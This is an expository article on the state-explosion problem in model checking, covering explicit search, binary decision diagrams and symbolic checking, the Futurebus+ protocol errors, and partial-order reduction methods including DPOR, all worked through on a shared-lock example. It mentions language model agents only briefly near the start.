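# State-space explosion in model checking: the techniques that reduced it and their counterparts for language model agents

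## What is model checking, and why does the number of states explode?

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether a system with finitely many states meets a given requirement. A program called a model checker searches the states that the system can reach. If it finds a sequence of steps that breaks the requirement, it prints that sequence. If it searches every reachable state without finding one, the requirement holds. According to Moshe Vardi's introduction to *Model Checking* (2009), the Turing Award lecture of Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, engineers have used the method on integrated circuits, communication protocols, device drivers, real-time embedded systems and security algorithms.

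The main obstacle to model checking is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components or variables in the system. Computer scientists call this state explosion. Even a relatively small system often has far more states than a realistic computer can handle (Valmari, 1998, *The state explosion problem*). Much of the research in the field has gone into ways around this problem (Clarke, Klieber and colleagues, 2012, *Model Checking and the State Explosion Problem*).

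Checking a language model agent is difficult for a similar reason. An agent is a language model that repeatedly acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and receives their results. Its possible runs multiply with every action and result, which raises the question of which remedies from model checking would also work for agents.

### States, steps and a shared lock

A state is a complete description of a system at one moment, sufficient to determine what the system can do next. Several steps may be possible from the same state. A transition system consists of a set of states, one or more of which are initial, and the steps that lead from one state to another. A path is a sequence of states in which a step leads from each state to the next. Paths may be finite or infinite, and many systems of interest, such as operating systems, ideally run forever.

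One small system serves as the example throughout. A number n of processes (programs that run side by side) share something that only one of them may use at a time, such as a file. A lock guards the file and has two values, free and taken. Each process is in one of three positions and goes round them in a circle:

1. From idle, a process can move to waiting at any time.
2. From waiting, it can move to critical, the position in which it uses the file, but only if the lock is free. The same step sets the lock to taken.
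3. From critical, it can move back to idle, and this step sets the lock to free.

At the start, all processes are idle and the lock is free. Only one process moves at a time, and nothing determines which one moves next, so the model checker considers every possible order. This is the usual way to represent parallel programs.

The example follows a two-process system in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986). Each process moves through a noncritical, a trying and a critical region of its code. The model includes only the moves between regions and leaves out what the processes compute inside them. This is reasonable because, as Clarke explained in a 2008 interview with Communications of the ACM, the part of such a program that handles synchronization does not depend on the data the processes exchange,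 so a program with a lot of data can still have a small finite skeleton.

How many states can the lock system reach? There are two cases.

- If no process is critical, the lock is free and each of the n processes is either idle or waiting. That makes 2^n states.
- If one process is critical, the lock is taken and nobody else can enter. There are n choices for the critical process, and each of the other n−1 processes is idle or waiting. That makes n·2^(n−1) states.

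At most one of the n processes can be critical at a time. The system can reach all 2^n states in which no process is critical and all n·2^(n−1) states in which exactly one is, for a total of (n+2)·2^(n−1). Two processes have 8 reachable states, ten have 6,144 and twenty have 11,534,336.

### Stating what the system must do

Requirements come in two main kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A finite path is enough to show a violation, because the bad thing happens at some definite point. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite path can refute it, because the good thing might still happen later. Merz, in *An introduction to model checking*, gives the example of a lift that must never move outside the range of existing floors (safety) and must eventually serve every request (liveness).

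Model checkers need these requirements in a formal language, usually a temporal logic, which adds a few operators for the order of events in time to ordinary logic. The early literature mostly uses two temporal logics. A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single path, and a system satisfies the formula if all its paths do. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the tree of possible futures branching from a state, and its operators apply to either all futures (A) or at least one (E).

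Mutual exclusion, the central requirement for the lock, is a safety property. For two processes it has this form in LTL, where C1 means "process 1 is critical":

G ¬(C1 ∧ C2)

Read aloud: "At every moment, it is not the case that process 1 and process 2 are both critical." G stands for "globally". A liveness property for the same system, this time in CTL and with W1 for "process 1 is waiting", is:

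AG (W1 → AF C1)

This formula means that on all paths, in every state, if process 1 is waiting, then on all paths from there it will at some point be critical. F stands for "at some point in the future". Both formulas come from Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, who call the waiting position "trying".

CTL can also express that something remains possible. The formula AG EF start, which has no equivalent in LTL, means that from every state the system can reach, some path leads back to the start. The lock satisfies this formula because any critical process can leave and any waiting process can then enter and leave in turn, until all are idle, although nothing guarantees that this will happen.

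The lock satisfies mutual exclusion but fails the liveness property. While process 1 waits, process 2 can start to wait, enter, and leave, and repeat these three steps forever, so that process 1 never enters. A path like this, which violates the property being checked, is called a counterexample. If a system with finitely many states violates a liveness property like this one, it always has a counterexample that consists of a finite path leading into a loop.

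The loop is a real fault only if we assume that the scheduler, the part of the operating system that decides which process runs, can leave process 1 waiting forever. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla therefore extended their algorithm so that it can consider only fair paths, such as those on which every process takes infinitely many steps. Process 1 takes no steps in the loop, so this restriction excludes the loop and the lock passes the check.

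### A faulty lock

In the correct lock, a process checks that the lock is free and takes it in one indivisible step. A common programming mistake splits this into two steps. The faulty variant has a fourth position, cleared, between waiting and critical. A waiting process that finds the lock free moves to cleared. Its next step takes the lock and enters the critical position without checking the lock again. As before, a process that leaves the critical position sets the lock to free, even if another process is still there.

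With two processes, the following path violates mutual exclusion:

1. Process 1 moves from idle to waiting.
2. Process 2 moves from idle to waiting.
3. Process 1 finds the lock free and moves to cleared.
4. Process 2 finds the lock free and moves to cleared.
5. Process 1 takes the lock and becomes critical.
6. Process 2 takes the lock as well and becomes critical.

No shorter counterexample exists, because each process needs three steps to become critical. The error occurs only if both processes check the lock before either takes it. If process 1 finishes all its steps before process 2 checks the lock, process 2 finds it taken and waits, as it should. A programmer could run the program many times without seeing the error, and might not be able to reproduce it after seeing it once. Clarke gives this trait of concurrency errors as the reason for looking beyond testing in his chapter of *25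 Years of Model Checking* (2008), edited by Grumberg and Veith.

With two processes, the faulty variant has 22 reachable states, while the correct lock has 8. Both processes are in their critical sections in only one of the 22.

### Explicit search

The most direct way to check a safety property is to go through the reachable states one at a time, keeping a set of visited states and a list of states still to explore.

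1. Put the initial states into the visited set and on the list.
2. Take the first state off the list. If it violates the property, stop and print the path that led to it.
3. Otherwise, compute all states that one step leads to. Add each of them that is not yet in the visited set to the set and to the end of the list, together with a note of the state it came from.
4. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty.

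When the program finds a bad state, it builds the counterexample by following the notes from step 3 back to the start. Because the list is first in, first out, the search reaches all states one step away before any state two steps away, so no counterexample is shorter than the first one it finds.

For the correct lock with two processes, we can write each state as two letters, the first for process 1 and the second for process 2, using I for idle, W for waiting and C for critical. The search starts at II and finds WI and IW. WI leads to CI and WW, both new. IW leads to WW, which is already in the set, and to IC, which is new. CI leads back to II and to CW, which is new. WW leads to CW again and to WC, which is new. The last three states on the list, IC, CW and WC, lead only to states already seen. The list is then empty, and the search has explored 8 states and followed 14 steps, 7 of which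 led to new states. The search never reached CC, so mutual exclusion holds.

This result covers every path of the system, including the infinite ones, although the search was finite and very small. Such a check is sound, meaning it never declares a faulty system correct. The guarantee applies only to the transition system that the checker received. If a programmer wrote the faulty lock but modelled the correct one, the search would report no error. In the Communications of the ACM interview, Sifakis began his discussion of the method's limitations with the need to build a faithful model, which he considered much harder for software than for hardware.

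A list of bad states is not enough to check liveness properties and nested formulas, so the algorithm of Clarke, Emerson and Sistla marks each state with the parts of the formula that are true there. It starts with the shortest parts (W1 and C1 in the example above), uses these marks to decide longer parts such as AF C1, and ends with the whole formula. For AF C1, it uses a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before turning back, and records the visited states in an array. Whenever the search finds a loop on which process 1 never becomes critical, AF C1 is false in the states of that loop. Each stage handles a state at most once, so the running time is proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the total number of states and steps.

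The visited set matters because a system usually has far more paths than states. The two-process lock has only 8 states, but 15,625,000 different paths of 30 steps start from II. A program that explored each path separately would examine the same few states millions of times and have no natural point to stop. With a visited set, the program explores onward from each state only once, however many paths lead to it. This is valid because a state, by definition, determines what can happen next, so how the system reached it makes no difference. The drawback is that the program needs enough memory to store every state it has seen.

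### Three sources of growth

Three different things grow quickly in systems of this kind, and they call for different remedies.

**Variables.** A system with n variables that are each true or false has up to 2^n states. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis give the example of an n-bit counter, which goes through all 2^n values. A 64-bit counter can give a program about 1.8 × 10^19 states, even if nothing else in the program changes.

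**Parallel components.** If n components run in parallel and each has k states, the whole system has up to k^n states, one for each combination. Each process of the lock has three positions, so n processes have 3^n combinations. The lock prevents the system from reaching any combination with two or more critical processes. For twenty processes, this removes more than 99 percent of the combinations, but the growth is still exponential because each additional process slightly more than doubles the number of reachable states. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm avoids this problem for every system.

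If n processes each take one step, they can do so in n! different orders (n factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n). Each order is a different path, but the paths share many states. For example, ten idle processes can start to wait in 3,628,800 different orders. These all end in the same state, and together they pass through only 1,024 states, one for each possible set of processes that have started waiting.

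| | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States of n true-or-false variables, 2^n | 4 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Combinations of n processes with three positions, 3^n | 9 | 59,049 | 3,486,784,401 |
| Reachable states of the lock, (n+2)·2^(n−1) | 8 | 6,144 | 11,534,336 |
| Orders of n events, n! | 2 | 3,628,800 | about 2.4 × 10^18 |

When a system records the order of events, different orders lead to different states. A lock that served processes in order of arrival, for example, would have to store the queue. The single state in which all ten processes are waiting would then become 3,628,800 states, one for each possible queue, and the search could no longer merge them using its visited set. What a designer includes in the state therefore greatly affects how much work a search can save.

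### Origins and early tools

Before model checking, formal verification mostly meant proofs by hand. Emerson recalled in the interview with Communications of the ACM that proving half a page of program correct could take a 15-page paper. Some engineers had already tried exhaustive search on communication protocols. Gregor Bochmann published such a method in 1978, and Colin West had built automated tools for a similar purpose. In November 1980, a program by Gerard Holzmann found its first real error in telephone switching software at AT&T. These methods checked for particular faults such as deadlocks, in which no process can move, but had no general language for requirements. Amir Pnueli had proposed temporal logic in 1977 as a way to reason about programs that run without end.

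Clarke and Emerson combined the two in a paper they presented in May 1981. Jean-Pierre Queille and Sifakis independently developed essentially the same method and described it in a technical report in June 1981 and a conference paper in 1982. The word "model" in the name takes its meaning from logic, where a structure is a model of a formula if the formula is true in it.

The first algorithm's running time grew with the square of the number of states, and Clarke later doubted that it could have handled 1,000 of them. The version with Sistla, which ran in time proportional to the number of states, became the program EMC. Clarke gives EMC's capacity as between 10,000 and 100,000 states, at roughly 100 states per second, in Grumberg and Veith's volume, and as about 40,000 states in the interview. That was enough to find previously unknown errors in several published circuit designs. EMC did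 not yet print counterexamples for false properties of the "on all paths" kind. Clarke's student Michael Browne added them to a successor in 1984, and Clarke reports that some people use model checkers for this feature alone.

At 100 states per second, EMC would have needed about a minute to check the lock with ten processes. With twenty processes, it would have needed 32 hours, and the number of states would have been more than a hundred times its capacity. By 2009, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis considered basic state-by-state checking adequate for systems of about a million states, 25 times EMC's capacity of 40,000. This increased the number of processes for which the lock could be checked from twelve to sixteen.

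## How can sets of states be searched without listing the states?

Explicit search stores every visited state separately, so it runs out of memory when there are too many. Symbolic model checking stores a set of states as one formula and computes the successors of all of them at once. Memory use then depends on the size of the formula, which can stay small even when the set is enormous.

### Formulas for sets and steps

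The first step is to describe each state with true-or-false variables. For process i of the lock, Wi means "process i is waiting" and Ci means "process i is critical". If both are false, the process is idle. T means the lock is taken. With n processes there are 2n+1 variables, and a state gives each one a value.

A formula over these variables stands for the set of states in which it is true. The formula C1, for example, stands for all states in which process 1 is critical. "And" gives the intersection of two sets, "or" their union, and "not" the complement of a set. The length of a formula depends little on the size of the set. With twenty processes, the formula for the initial state has 41 parts, one for each variable. Dropping the twenty parts about waiting makes the formula shorter but true in 1,048,576 states, because each process may then be idle or waiting.

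A step connects two states, so its formula needs a second copy of the variables for the state afterwards, which we mark with a prime. In the two-process lock, process 1 enters its critical position by this step:

W1 ∧ ¬T ∧ C1′ ∧ ¬W1′ ∧ T′ ∧ (W2′ ↔ W2) ∧ (C2′ ↔ C2)

In words, this formula means that process 1 is waiting and the lock is free before the step, and that afterwards process 1 is critical and no longer waiting, the lock is taken, and process 2 is unchanged. Each process has three moves, so n processes need 3n such formulas. Joining them with "or" gives a single formula R, the transition relation, which is true for a pair of states if a step leads from the first to the second.

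Many different ordinary formulas can represent the same set of states, and it is hard to tell whether two long formulas do. A search has to detect when its set has stopped growing, so it needs a notation in which equal sets always have the same representation. Binary decision diagrams (BDDs), in the form Randal Bryant described in 1986, have this property.

### Building a binary decision diagram

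The condition that at most one of three processes is critical depends on C1, C2 and C3, which we test in that order.

1. Draw the full decision tree. It tests C1 at the top, then C2 on both branches, then C3 on all four. That makes seven tests and eight leaves. A leaf is 1 if at most one variable on the way to it was true and 0 otherwise.
2. Merge the leaves, so that only one 1 and one 0 remain.
3. Merge equal tests, meaning tests of the same variable whose branches lead to the same places. If exactly one of C1 and C2 is true, it does not matter which: in both cases C3 must be false. The two tests of C3 become one.
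4. Remove redundant tests, meaning those whose two branches lead to the same place. If C1 and C2 are both false, the condition holds whatever C3 is. If both are true, it fails whatever C3 is. Neither case needs a test of C3.

The procedure repeats steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. Six nodes remain of the tree's 15: one test of C1, two of C2, one of C3 and the two leaves. Following a state's branches from the top to a leaf shows whether the state belongs to the set.

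Programs start with diagrams for single variables and combine them, so they never build the full tree, which would have exponential size. To compute "f and g", a program starts at the top of both diagrams, splits on whichever variable comes first in the order, and solves the two smaller problems in the same way. It records the answer for each pair of nodes so that it handles each pair only once. The work is therefore at most proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes.

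With a fixed variable order, each function has exactly one diagram. Each node stands for the function that remains once the earlier variables have their values. In the example, the single test of C3 stands for the remaining function "C3 is false". Merging ensures that no two nodes stand for the same remaining function, and removal ensures that every node tests a variable that affects the result. The remaining functions depend only on the original function and the order, so the finished diagram is the same however it was built. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, compare a BDD to the smallest finite automaton that reads the variables' values as a string of zeros and ones and accepts the strings that make the formula true.

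A program can therefore compare two sets in constant time by checking whether they have the same top node. The empty set is always the single leaf 0, so once a program has built the diagram of a formula, it can immediately check whether any assignment makes the formula true. This problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for it, so building the diagram must sometimes take a very long time. Burch and colleagues accordingly claim only that BDDs perform well for certain useful classes of functions.

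### Searching with sets

Let S be a set of states and x all the unprimed variables together. The states that one step from S leads to, called the image of S, are:

Image(x′) = ∃x [ S(x) ∧ R(x, x′) ]

In words, x′ is in the image if there is some state x in S with a step from x to x′. The program removes the "there is" one variable at a time: some value of v makes f true if f is true with v = 0 or with v = 1, so it computes both versions and joins them with "or". It then renames the primed variables to unprimed ones. The search is a short loop:

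1. Let S be the set of initial states.
2. Compute the image of S and add it to S.
3. If S has not changed, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The loop always ends, because S can only grow and the number of states is finite. For the lock with two processes, S has 1 state at first, then 3, 6 and 8. The fourth image adds nothing, so these 8 are all the reachable states. The states furthest from the start have one process critical and all others waiting. Reaching them takes n+1 steps, and one more image confirms that there are no new states, so n processes need n+2 images. With twenty processes, the program computes 22 images and never handles a state individually.

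To check mutual exclusion, the program intersects S with the formula C1 ∧ C2 and tests whether the result is the leaf 0. If it is not, the program can print a counterexample, provided it kept the set from each round. It picks one bad state, finds a state in the previous round's set with a step to it, and continues backwards to the start. In the faulty lock, the first bad state appears in the sixth round, which gives a path of six steps.

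Checking a liveness property requires a loop that shrinks a set of states. To check whether process 1 can stay out of its critical position forever, the model checker starts with all states in which process 1 is not critical and repeatedly removes those with no step to a state in the set. Each remaining state starts an infinite path on which process 1 is never critical. The two-process lock has six states in which process 1 is not critical, and the loop removes none of them. In one of them process 1 is waiting, so the lock fails the liveness property. Fairness conditions require a second loop inside the first.

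Other researchers had already used BDDs in this way for particular tasks. In 1989, Coudert, Berthet and Madre compared pairs of deterministic machines, and Bose and Fisher checked CTL formulas on synchronous circuits, though without liveness or fairness. *Symbolic model checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) presented a general method and won a Test-of-Time Award twenty years later. It expressed the growing and shrinking loops in the mu-calculus, a logic with operators for the smallest and largest sets that satisfy an equation. A single algorithm for this logic can check CTL formulas, decide whether linear temporal formulas are satisfiable, and compare two systems in several ways.

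The search can also require too many rounds. A 64-bit counter that starts at zero reaches one new value per round, so the loop would need 2^64 rounds even if every diagram were small. Burch and colleagues describe iterative squaring, which computes the pairs of states at most 2 steps apart, then 4, then 8, and so on. The counter then needs only about 64 rounds, but they warn that in many cases the diagrams for these pairs become impractically large.

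### The lock, and the order of the variables

The diagram of the lock's reachable states is small if the variables are in the order C1, W1, C2, W2 and so on, with T at the end. A program that reads them in this order has to store only whether any process so far was critical. If none was, the next process may be in any position. If one was, the next process may only be idle or waiting. At the end, T must be true if there was a critical process and false otherwise.

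Each process after the first needs two tests of Ci, one for each value of the stored fact, and one test of Wi to exclude the meaningless combination in which a process is both waiting and critical. The first process needs one test fewer and T needs two, for a total of 3n+1 tests.

| | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable states | 8 | 6,144 | 11,534,336 | about 6.5 × 10^31 |
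| Tests in the diagram | 7 | 31 | 61 | 301 |

The sets that arise during the search need larger diagrams than the final set. After k rounds, S contains the states within k steps of the start, and a program also has to count the waiting processes to recognize them. The number of tests in these diagrams can grow with the square of n. This is still manageable, but the largest diagram built during the search has to fit in memory, so a search can need a lot of memory even if the final diagram is small.

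The order of the variables can matter much more than this. Many parts of the transition relation require something to stay the same, which amounts to testing whether two n-bit numbers x and y are equal. Suppose the order is x1, y1, x2, y2 and so on. For each position, the diagram needs one node to test the x bit and two to test the y bit, one for each value of the x bit. After a match, only the later positions matter. The diagram has 3n+2 nodes, including the two leaves.

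If all bits of x come before all bits of y, the program must have stored the whole of x by the time it reaches y1, because each of the 2^n values of x requires a different y. The tests of x form a full tree with 2^n−1 nodes. The tests of y start with 2^n nodes, and the number halves with each further bit until two are left, which adds 2^(n+1)−2. With the two leaves, the total is 3·2^n−1. For 8-bit numbers, this order gives 767 nodes, compared with 26 for the previous order. For 32-bit numbers, it gives 12,884,901,887, compared with 98.

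For this reason, model checkers usually put each variable next to its primed copy. Finding the best variable order is NP-hard, so tools rely on rules of thumb for the rest of the order, such as keeping variables that influence each other close together.

### Pipelines with 10^29 states

To test the method, Burch and colleagues checked a family of processor pipelines. Each instruction passes through three stages, in which the circuit reads two numbers from a file of four registers, combines them in an arithmetic unit, and writes the result back to a register. A bypass makes each result available to the next instruction before the result reaches the register file. Every arriving instruction had to leave the right result in its destination register, allowing for the pipeline's delay.

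The team varied the width of the registers from 1 to 12 bits. With 12 bits, the pipeline has about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states, roughly as many as 97 independent bits can represent. At 100 states per second, EMC would have needed about 5 × 10^19 years to check it. For an 8-bit pipeline whose only operation was exclusive-or, the BDD for the transition relation had 42,000 nodes, and the check took about 22 minutes on a Sun 3/60 workstation.

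The growth rate matters more than any single size. For large register widths, the number of nodes in the transition relation was proportional to the number of bits per register, so the running time grew only polynomially. Burch and colleagues attribute the linear growth in nodes to the variable order, which kept all variables for the same bit position together. Only a fixed number of signals, the control bits and the carry of the addition, pass from one position to the next. As in the lock example, the diagram grows linearly because a program has to store only a fixed amount of information at each point.

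Clarke told Communications of the ACM that his student Ken McMillan came up with the idea for symbolic model checking. He said the group could then check some examples with 10^100 states, but that the technique still could not handle the state explosion in many cases. The number of states is a poor measure of difficulty. The lock passes 10^100 states at 325 processes, yet the diagram of its reachable set then has only 976 tests.

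### Errors in the Futurebus+ standard

Checking Futurebus+, a published standard, was a more convincing demonstration than checking the pipelines, which were test circuits. The engineering association IEEE issued Futurebus+ in 1991 as a standard for a high-performance bus, the shared connection between processors and memory. Each processor keeps copies of memory in a cache, and a protocol has to ensure that no processor reads an outdated copy. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (1993), in *Verification of the Futurebus+ Cache Coherence Protocol*, checked this protocol with McMillan's model checker SMV.

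According to Poturalski (2005), in *Weryfikacja Futurebus+*, a Polish summary of the work, the team checked configurations with up to eight processors and three buses, and the largest needed about 150,000 BDD nodes. They found several errors, some with a single bus and some with several, and proposed a correction for each. One of the single-bus errors goes as follows:

1. Processor 1 has the only cached copy of a piece of memory and has not changed it.
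2. Processor 2 asks to read the same piece.
3. The memory postpones its answer and releases the bus, as the protocol allows.
4. Processor 1 observes the request but still treats its copy as exclusive.
5. Processor 1 writes to its copy. Because the copy counts as exclusive, it does so without announcing this on the bus.
6. The memory sends its postponed answer, and processor 2 receives the old value.

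The two processors now hold different values for the same data in memory. To correct this, processor 1 must mark its copy as shared as soon as it detects that the memory has postponed its answer. As in the faulty lock, the error occurs only when events happen in a particular order, in this case when a write falls between a request and its answer.

The team found ambiguities in the standard before running the checker, because writing a formal model required settling every detail. For instance, the standard did not describe how the bridges between buses should behave. The model was much simpler than the real bus. It had one memory module with a single line of one bit, and each transaction was one step. The errors were still faults in the protocol's rules, and the team could propose changes to the standard to fix them. Finding no further errors is weaker evidence, because the team checked only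 the simplified model, and only in certain sizes.

### Where the diagrams become too large

Burch and colleagues expected that an arithmetic unit capable of multiplication would quickly make the diagrams unmanageable. Multiplication combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, whereas addition only passes a carry from one bit position to the next. Bryant proved in 1991 that the diagram for the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers grows exponentially with n, whatever the variable order.

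The core of the proof is a counting argument. Under any order, a program reaches a point where it has read half the bits of the first number. Fixing some inputs cannot make a diagram larger, so we may choose a second number with exactly two 1s. The product is then the sum of two shifted copies of the first number, and the addition pairs bits that are a fixed distance apart. Among the pairs with one bit from the lower half of the number and one from the upper half, there are at least n²/8 in which the program has read exactly one of the two bits at that point. There are fewer than n possible distances, so at some distance the addition combines about n/8 of these pairs.

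Whether a carry reaches the middle bit depends on those pairs. With suitable values for the bits outside the pairs, each of the roughly 2^(n/8) combinations of bits already read leaves a different function of the unread bits, so the diagram needs a separate node for each combination.

For 64-bit numbers, this argument proves only that at least about 256 nodes are needed, which any computer could store. The theorem shows that no order remains good as multipliers grow, but the warning about real circuits is a practical judgment by people who had built the tools.

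A different representation might do better on multiplication, and Burch and colleagues note that their algorithm would work with other representations. Satisfiability solvers later became the main alternative to BDDs. But no notation can compress every set. With m variables there are 2^(2^m) sets of assignments, and most of them need about 2^m bits in any notation, as much as a plain list with one bit for each assignment. Symbolic model checking succeeds because the sets that arise in practice are unusually regular. Engineers build systems from many similar parts that exchange little information, and a BDD with a good variable order exploits this.

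The set of states is much less regular for a lock that serves processes in order of arrival. No process may appear in its queue twice, so a program that checks a full queue from front to back has to store which processes it has already read. For n processes there are 2^n possible sets of these, and each added process doubles the number.

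## When is it enough to check one order of events?

A search with BDDs stores states compactly but still covers every reachable state. Partial-order reduction skips some of them. Many paths of a parallel system differ only in the order of steps that have no effect on each other, and checking one of these orders is often enough.

In the lock example, n idle processes can start to wait in n! orders, which together pass through 2^n states. A search that follows one fixed order, from process 1 to process n, visits only n+1 states and reaches the same final state. For ten processes, that is 11 states instead of 1,024. The difficulty is knowing when a search can ignore the other orders without missing an error.

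### Independent steps

In this section, a step is an action such as "process 1 starts to wait", which can happen in many different states. A step is enabled in a state if the system can take it there. According to Flanagan and Godefroid (2005), in *Dynamic partial-order reduction for model checking software*, two steps a and b are independent if the following holds in every state of the system:

1. Taking a neither enables nor disables b, and taking b neither enables nor disables a.
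2. If both are enabled, a followed by b leads to the same state as b followed by a.

Two independent steps form a diamond. With two processes that both start to wait, it looks like this:

```
        II
       /  \
     WI    IW
       \  /
        WW
```

In the lock, the step from idle to waiting is independent of everything other processes do. Two processes' steps into the critical position are dependent because whichever happens first disables the other. Leaving the critical position enables other processes to enter, so leaving and entering are dependent too.

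For ordinary programs, tools use rules that are easy to check. Two reads of the same variable are independent, as are two writes to different variables. The tools treat two writes to the same variable as dependent, even though they would commute if they wrote the same value. Treating independent steps as dependent only slows the check, whereas the opposite mistake can make the tool miss an error.

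### Equivalent orders

If two neighbouring steps of a path are independent, we can swap them without changing where the path ends. The orders we can turn into each other by such swaps form an equivalence class, called a Mazurkiewicz trace. Within a class, dependent steps always come in the same order, and the other steps can come in any order that fits around them. These constraints define a partial order on the steps, which gives the method its name.

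A class of equivalent orders can be large. In the six-step counterexample for the faulty lock, there are 12 orders in which both processes check the lock before either takes it, and all of them lead to the same violation. These orders are equivalent, so a search that tries any one of them finds the error. A tool that treats all writes to the same variable as dependent would split them into two classes of six, because both processes write to the lock when they take it.

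### Choosing the steps to explore

A checker cannot list all orders first and then sort them into classes, since listing them is the work it is trying to avoid. Instead, at each state it selects some of the enabled steps and explores only those. Doron Peled's ample sets, from 1993, are one way to make the selection. A set of enabled steps is ample if it meets four conditions:

1. Non-emptiness: if any step is enabled, the set contains at least one. Without this condition, a search could select nothing in the initial state and pass the faulty lock after visiting a single state.
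2. Dependency: on every path of the full system from this state, no step that depends on a member of the set happens before some member does. Suppose process 1 is about to change x from 0 to 1, and process 2 is about to read x and will fail if it reads 0. A search that selects only the write never sees the failure.
3. Visibility: unless the set contains all enabled steps, none of its members changes anything the requirement mentions. Take the requirement that process 2 of the lock never starts to wait before process 1 has done so. This is false, but a search that always lets process 1 start first would report that it is true.
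4. Cycles: if a step is enabled somewhere on a loop of the reduced search, at least one state on that loop has the step in its set. Suppose we add a clock to the lock that keeps flipping a bit no process reads. A search that selects only the clock's step is back at the initial state after two steps and ends before any process has moved.

The visibility condition makes the reduction depend on the requirement. Mutual exclusion mentions only the critical positions, so the search may fix the order in which processes start to wait. If the requirement also mentions which processes are waiting, those steps become visible, and the search may no longer take one of them and postpone the alternatives. The reduction does not work for requirements about the very next state, because reordering invisible steps changes how many of them lie between two visible ones. *The state explosion problem* describes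 restricting the questions one can answer as a common drawback of methods that search a subset of the states.

The dependency condition refers to every path of the full system, so a checker needs a stricter condition that it can test more cheaply. Antti Valmari's stubborn sets, which date from the late 1980s, provide one. A basic version of the method works as follows:

1. Put one enabled step into the set.
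2. For each enabled step in the set, add all steps that depend on it.
3. For each disabled step in the set, pick one reason why it is disabled and add all steps that could remove that reason.
4. Repeat this until nothing new comes in, then explore the enabled members.

If all processes of the lock are idle, we can start the set with process 1's step from idle to waiting. Only process 1's other two steps depend on this one, so we add them. Both are disabled, because process 1 cannot enter unless it is waiting or leave unless it is critical. Only process 1's own steps can change its state, so the set is complete, with one enabled member. If all processes are waiting, starting with process 1's entry adds the entries of all the others, and the search has to explore all n.

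To check mutual exclusion in this way, the search lets the processes start waiting one after another in a fixed order, then tries each of the n possible entries. After each entry, the process leaves and immediately goes back to waiting. Every loop passes through the state in which all processes are waiting, where the search explores every enabled step, so the cycle condition holds. The search visits 3n states, which for twenty processes is 60 instead of 11,534,336.

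Patrice Godefroid's persistent sets use only the dependency condition. A set of enabled steps is persistent if everything the system can do without using a member of the set is independent of all its members. The enabled members of a stubborn set, as computed above, form a persistent set, and an ample set is a persistent set that meets the additional conditions. Flanagan and Godefroid recall that exploring persistent sets is enough to find every deadlock. If the system has no loops, this exploration also reaches every local state of each process, which is enough to find failed assertions in the processes' code. *Unfolding-based Partial Order Reduction* (2015) notes, however, that some versions of stubborn sets do not rely on commutativity.

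Sleep sets, also due to Godefroid, keep track of steps the search has already explored. After the search has explored step a from a state and turns to step b, it adds a to the sleep set. It does not take a again until a step that depends on a has happened, because doing so would only repeat an equivalent order. Used alone, sleep sets reduce the number of steps the search follows but not the number of states it visits. When ten processes start to wait, a search with sleep sets still visits all 1,024 states, but it follows 1,023 steps instead of 5,120. Tools often combine sleep sets with persistent sets.

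Godefroid, Peled, Valmari and Pierre Wolper received the CAV (2014) award for these algorithms at the annual conference on computer-aided verification.

### Finding conflicts while the program runs

To compute a persistent set in advance, a tool has to determine which variables each process might use later. For programs in languages such as C, it often can't do this precisely. Flanagan and Godefroid give the example of Indexer, a program in which several threads (processes that share memory) insert numbers into a table with 128 entries. Each number determines its own position. An analysis of the code can't realistically predict these positions, so it has to treat any two insertions as possibly conflicting, and the persistent sets then give almost no reduction.

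Their solution, dynamic partial-order reduction (DPOR), executes the program and records the conflicts that actually occur:

1. Run the program to the end in an arbitrary order.
2. For each step of the run, look for the last earlier step by another process that conflicts with it and that could also have come after it.
3. At the state just before that earlier step, note a process to run instead, so that the two conflicting steps may happen in the opposite order.
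4. Go back to the latest state with an untried process, run that process and continue to the end. Repeat this until no untried process is left.

In a small example, two processes share the variables x and y. Process 1 executes x=1 and then x=2, while process 2 executes y=1 and then x=3. Their steps can run in six orders. The first run executes all of process 1 before process 2. Because x=3 conflicts with x=2, the algorithm returns to the point before x=2 and runs process 2 there. In this second run, x=3 comes before x=2 but still after x=1. Since x=3 also conflicts with x=1, a third run starts with process 2. The three runs cover all three equivalence classes and both possible final values of x.

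Flanagan and Godefroid proved that the steps this algorithm explores from each state form a persistent set. The algorithm does stateless model checking, which means it keeps no set of visited states, because recognizing when two states of a large program are the same takes a lot of computation. It needs little memory, but every run has to end, and the search may explore a state again if it reaches it through orders that are not equivalent.

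With up to 11 threads, no two threads of Indexer use the same table entry, so DPOR needed only one run. The search based on static analysis quickly became too large. In a second program, modelled on how a file system allocates disk blocks, DPOR needed only one run for up to 13 threads. DPOR does not always do better, because it picks its first step arbitrarily and static analysis can sometimes find a smaller persistent set that does not contain this step. Tools can use both methods together.

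### Exactly one run per class

DPOR explores at least one run from each class. With sleep sets, it never completes two equivalent runs, but it may start a redundant run and have to abandon it when every enabled step is asleep.

*Truly Stateless, Optimal Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (Kokologiannakis, Marmanis and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with three threads. One writes x, another writes y, and the third reads x and then y. The 12 possible orders fall into four classes, depending on whether each read comes before or after the write to the same variable. In an unlucky search, DPOR first explores the runs that begin with the write to x or the read of x, and then starts a run with the write to y. Both earlier choices are asleep, and the write to y wakes neither of them, so the run ends after one step. This wastes little work here, but in some programs the number of abandoned runs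 grows exponentially while the number of classes grows only linearly.

*Optimal Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (Abdulla, Aronis and colleagues, 2014) solved this problem in two stages. It first replaced persistent sets with source sets, which can be smaller. Suppose one process writes x while several readers each read a private variable and then x. A persistent set that contains the writer must also contain every reader, because each will eventually read x. A source set needs only the writer and one reader, because any run that begins with another reader's private read is equivalent to a run that begins with the chosen reader's.

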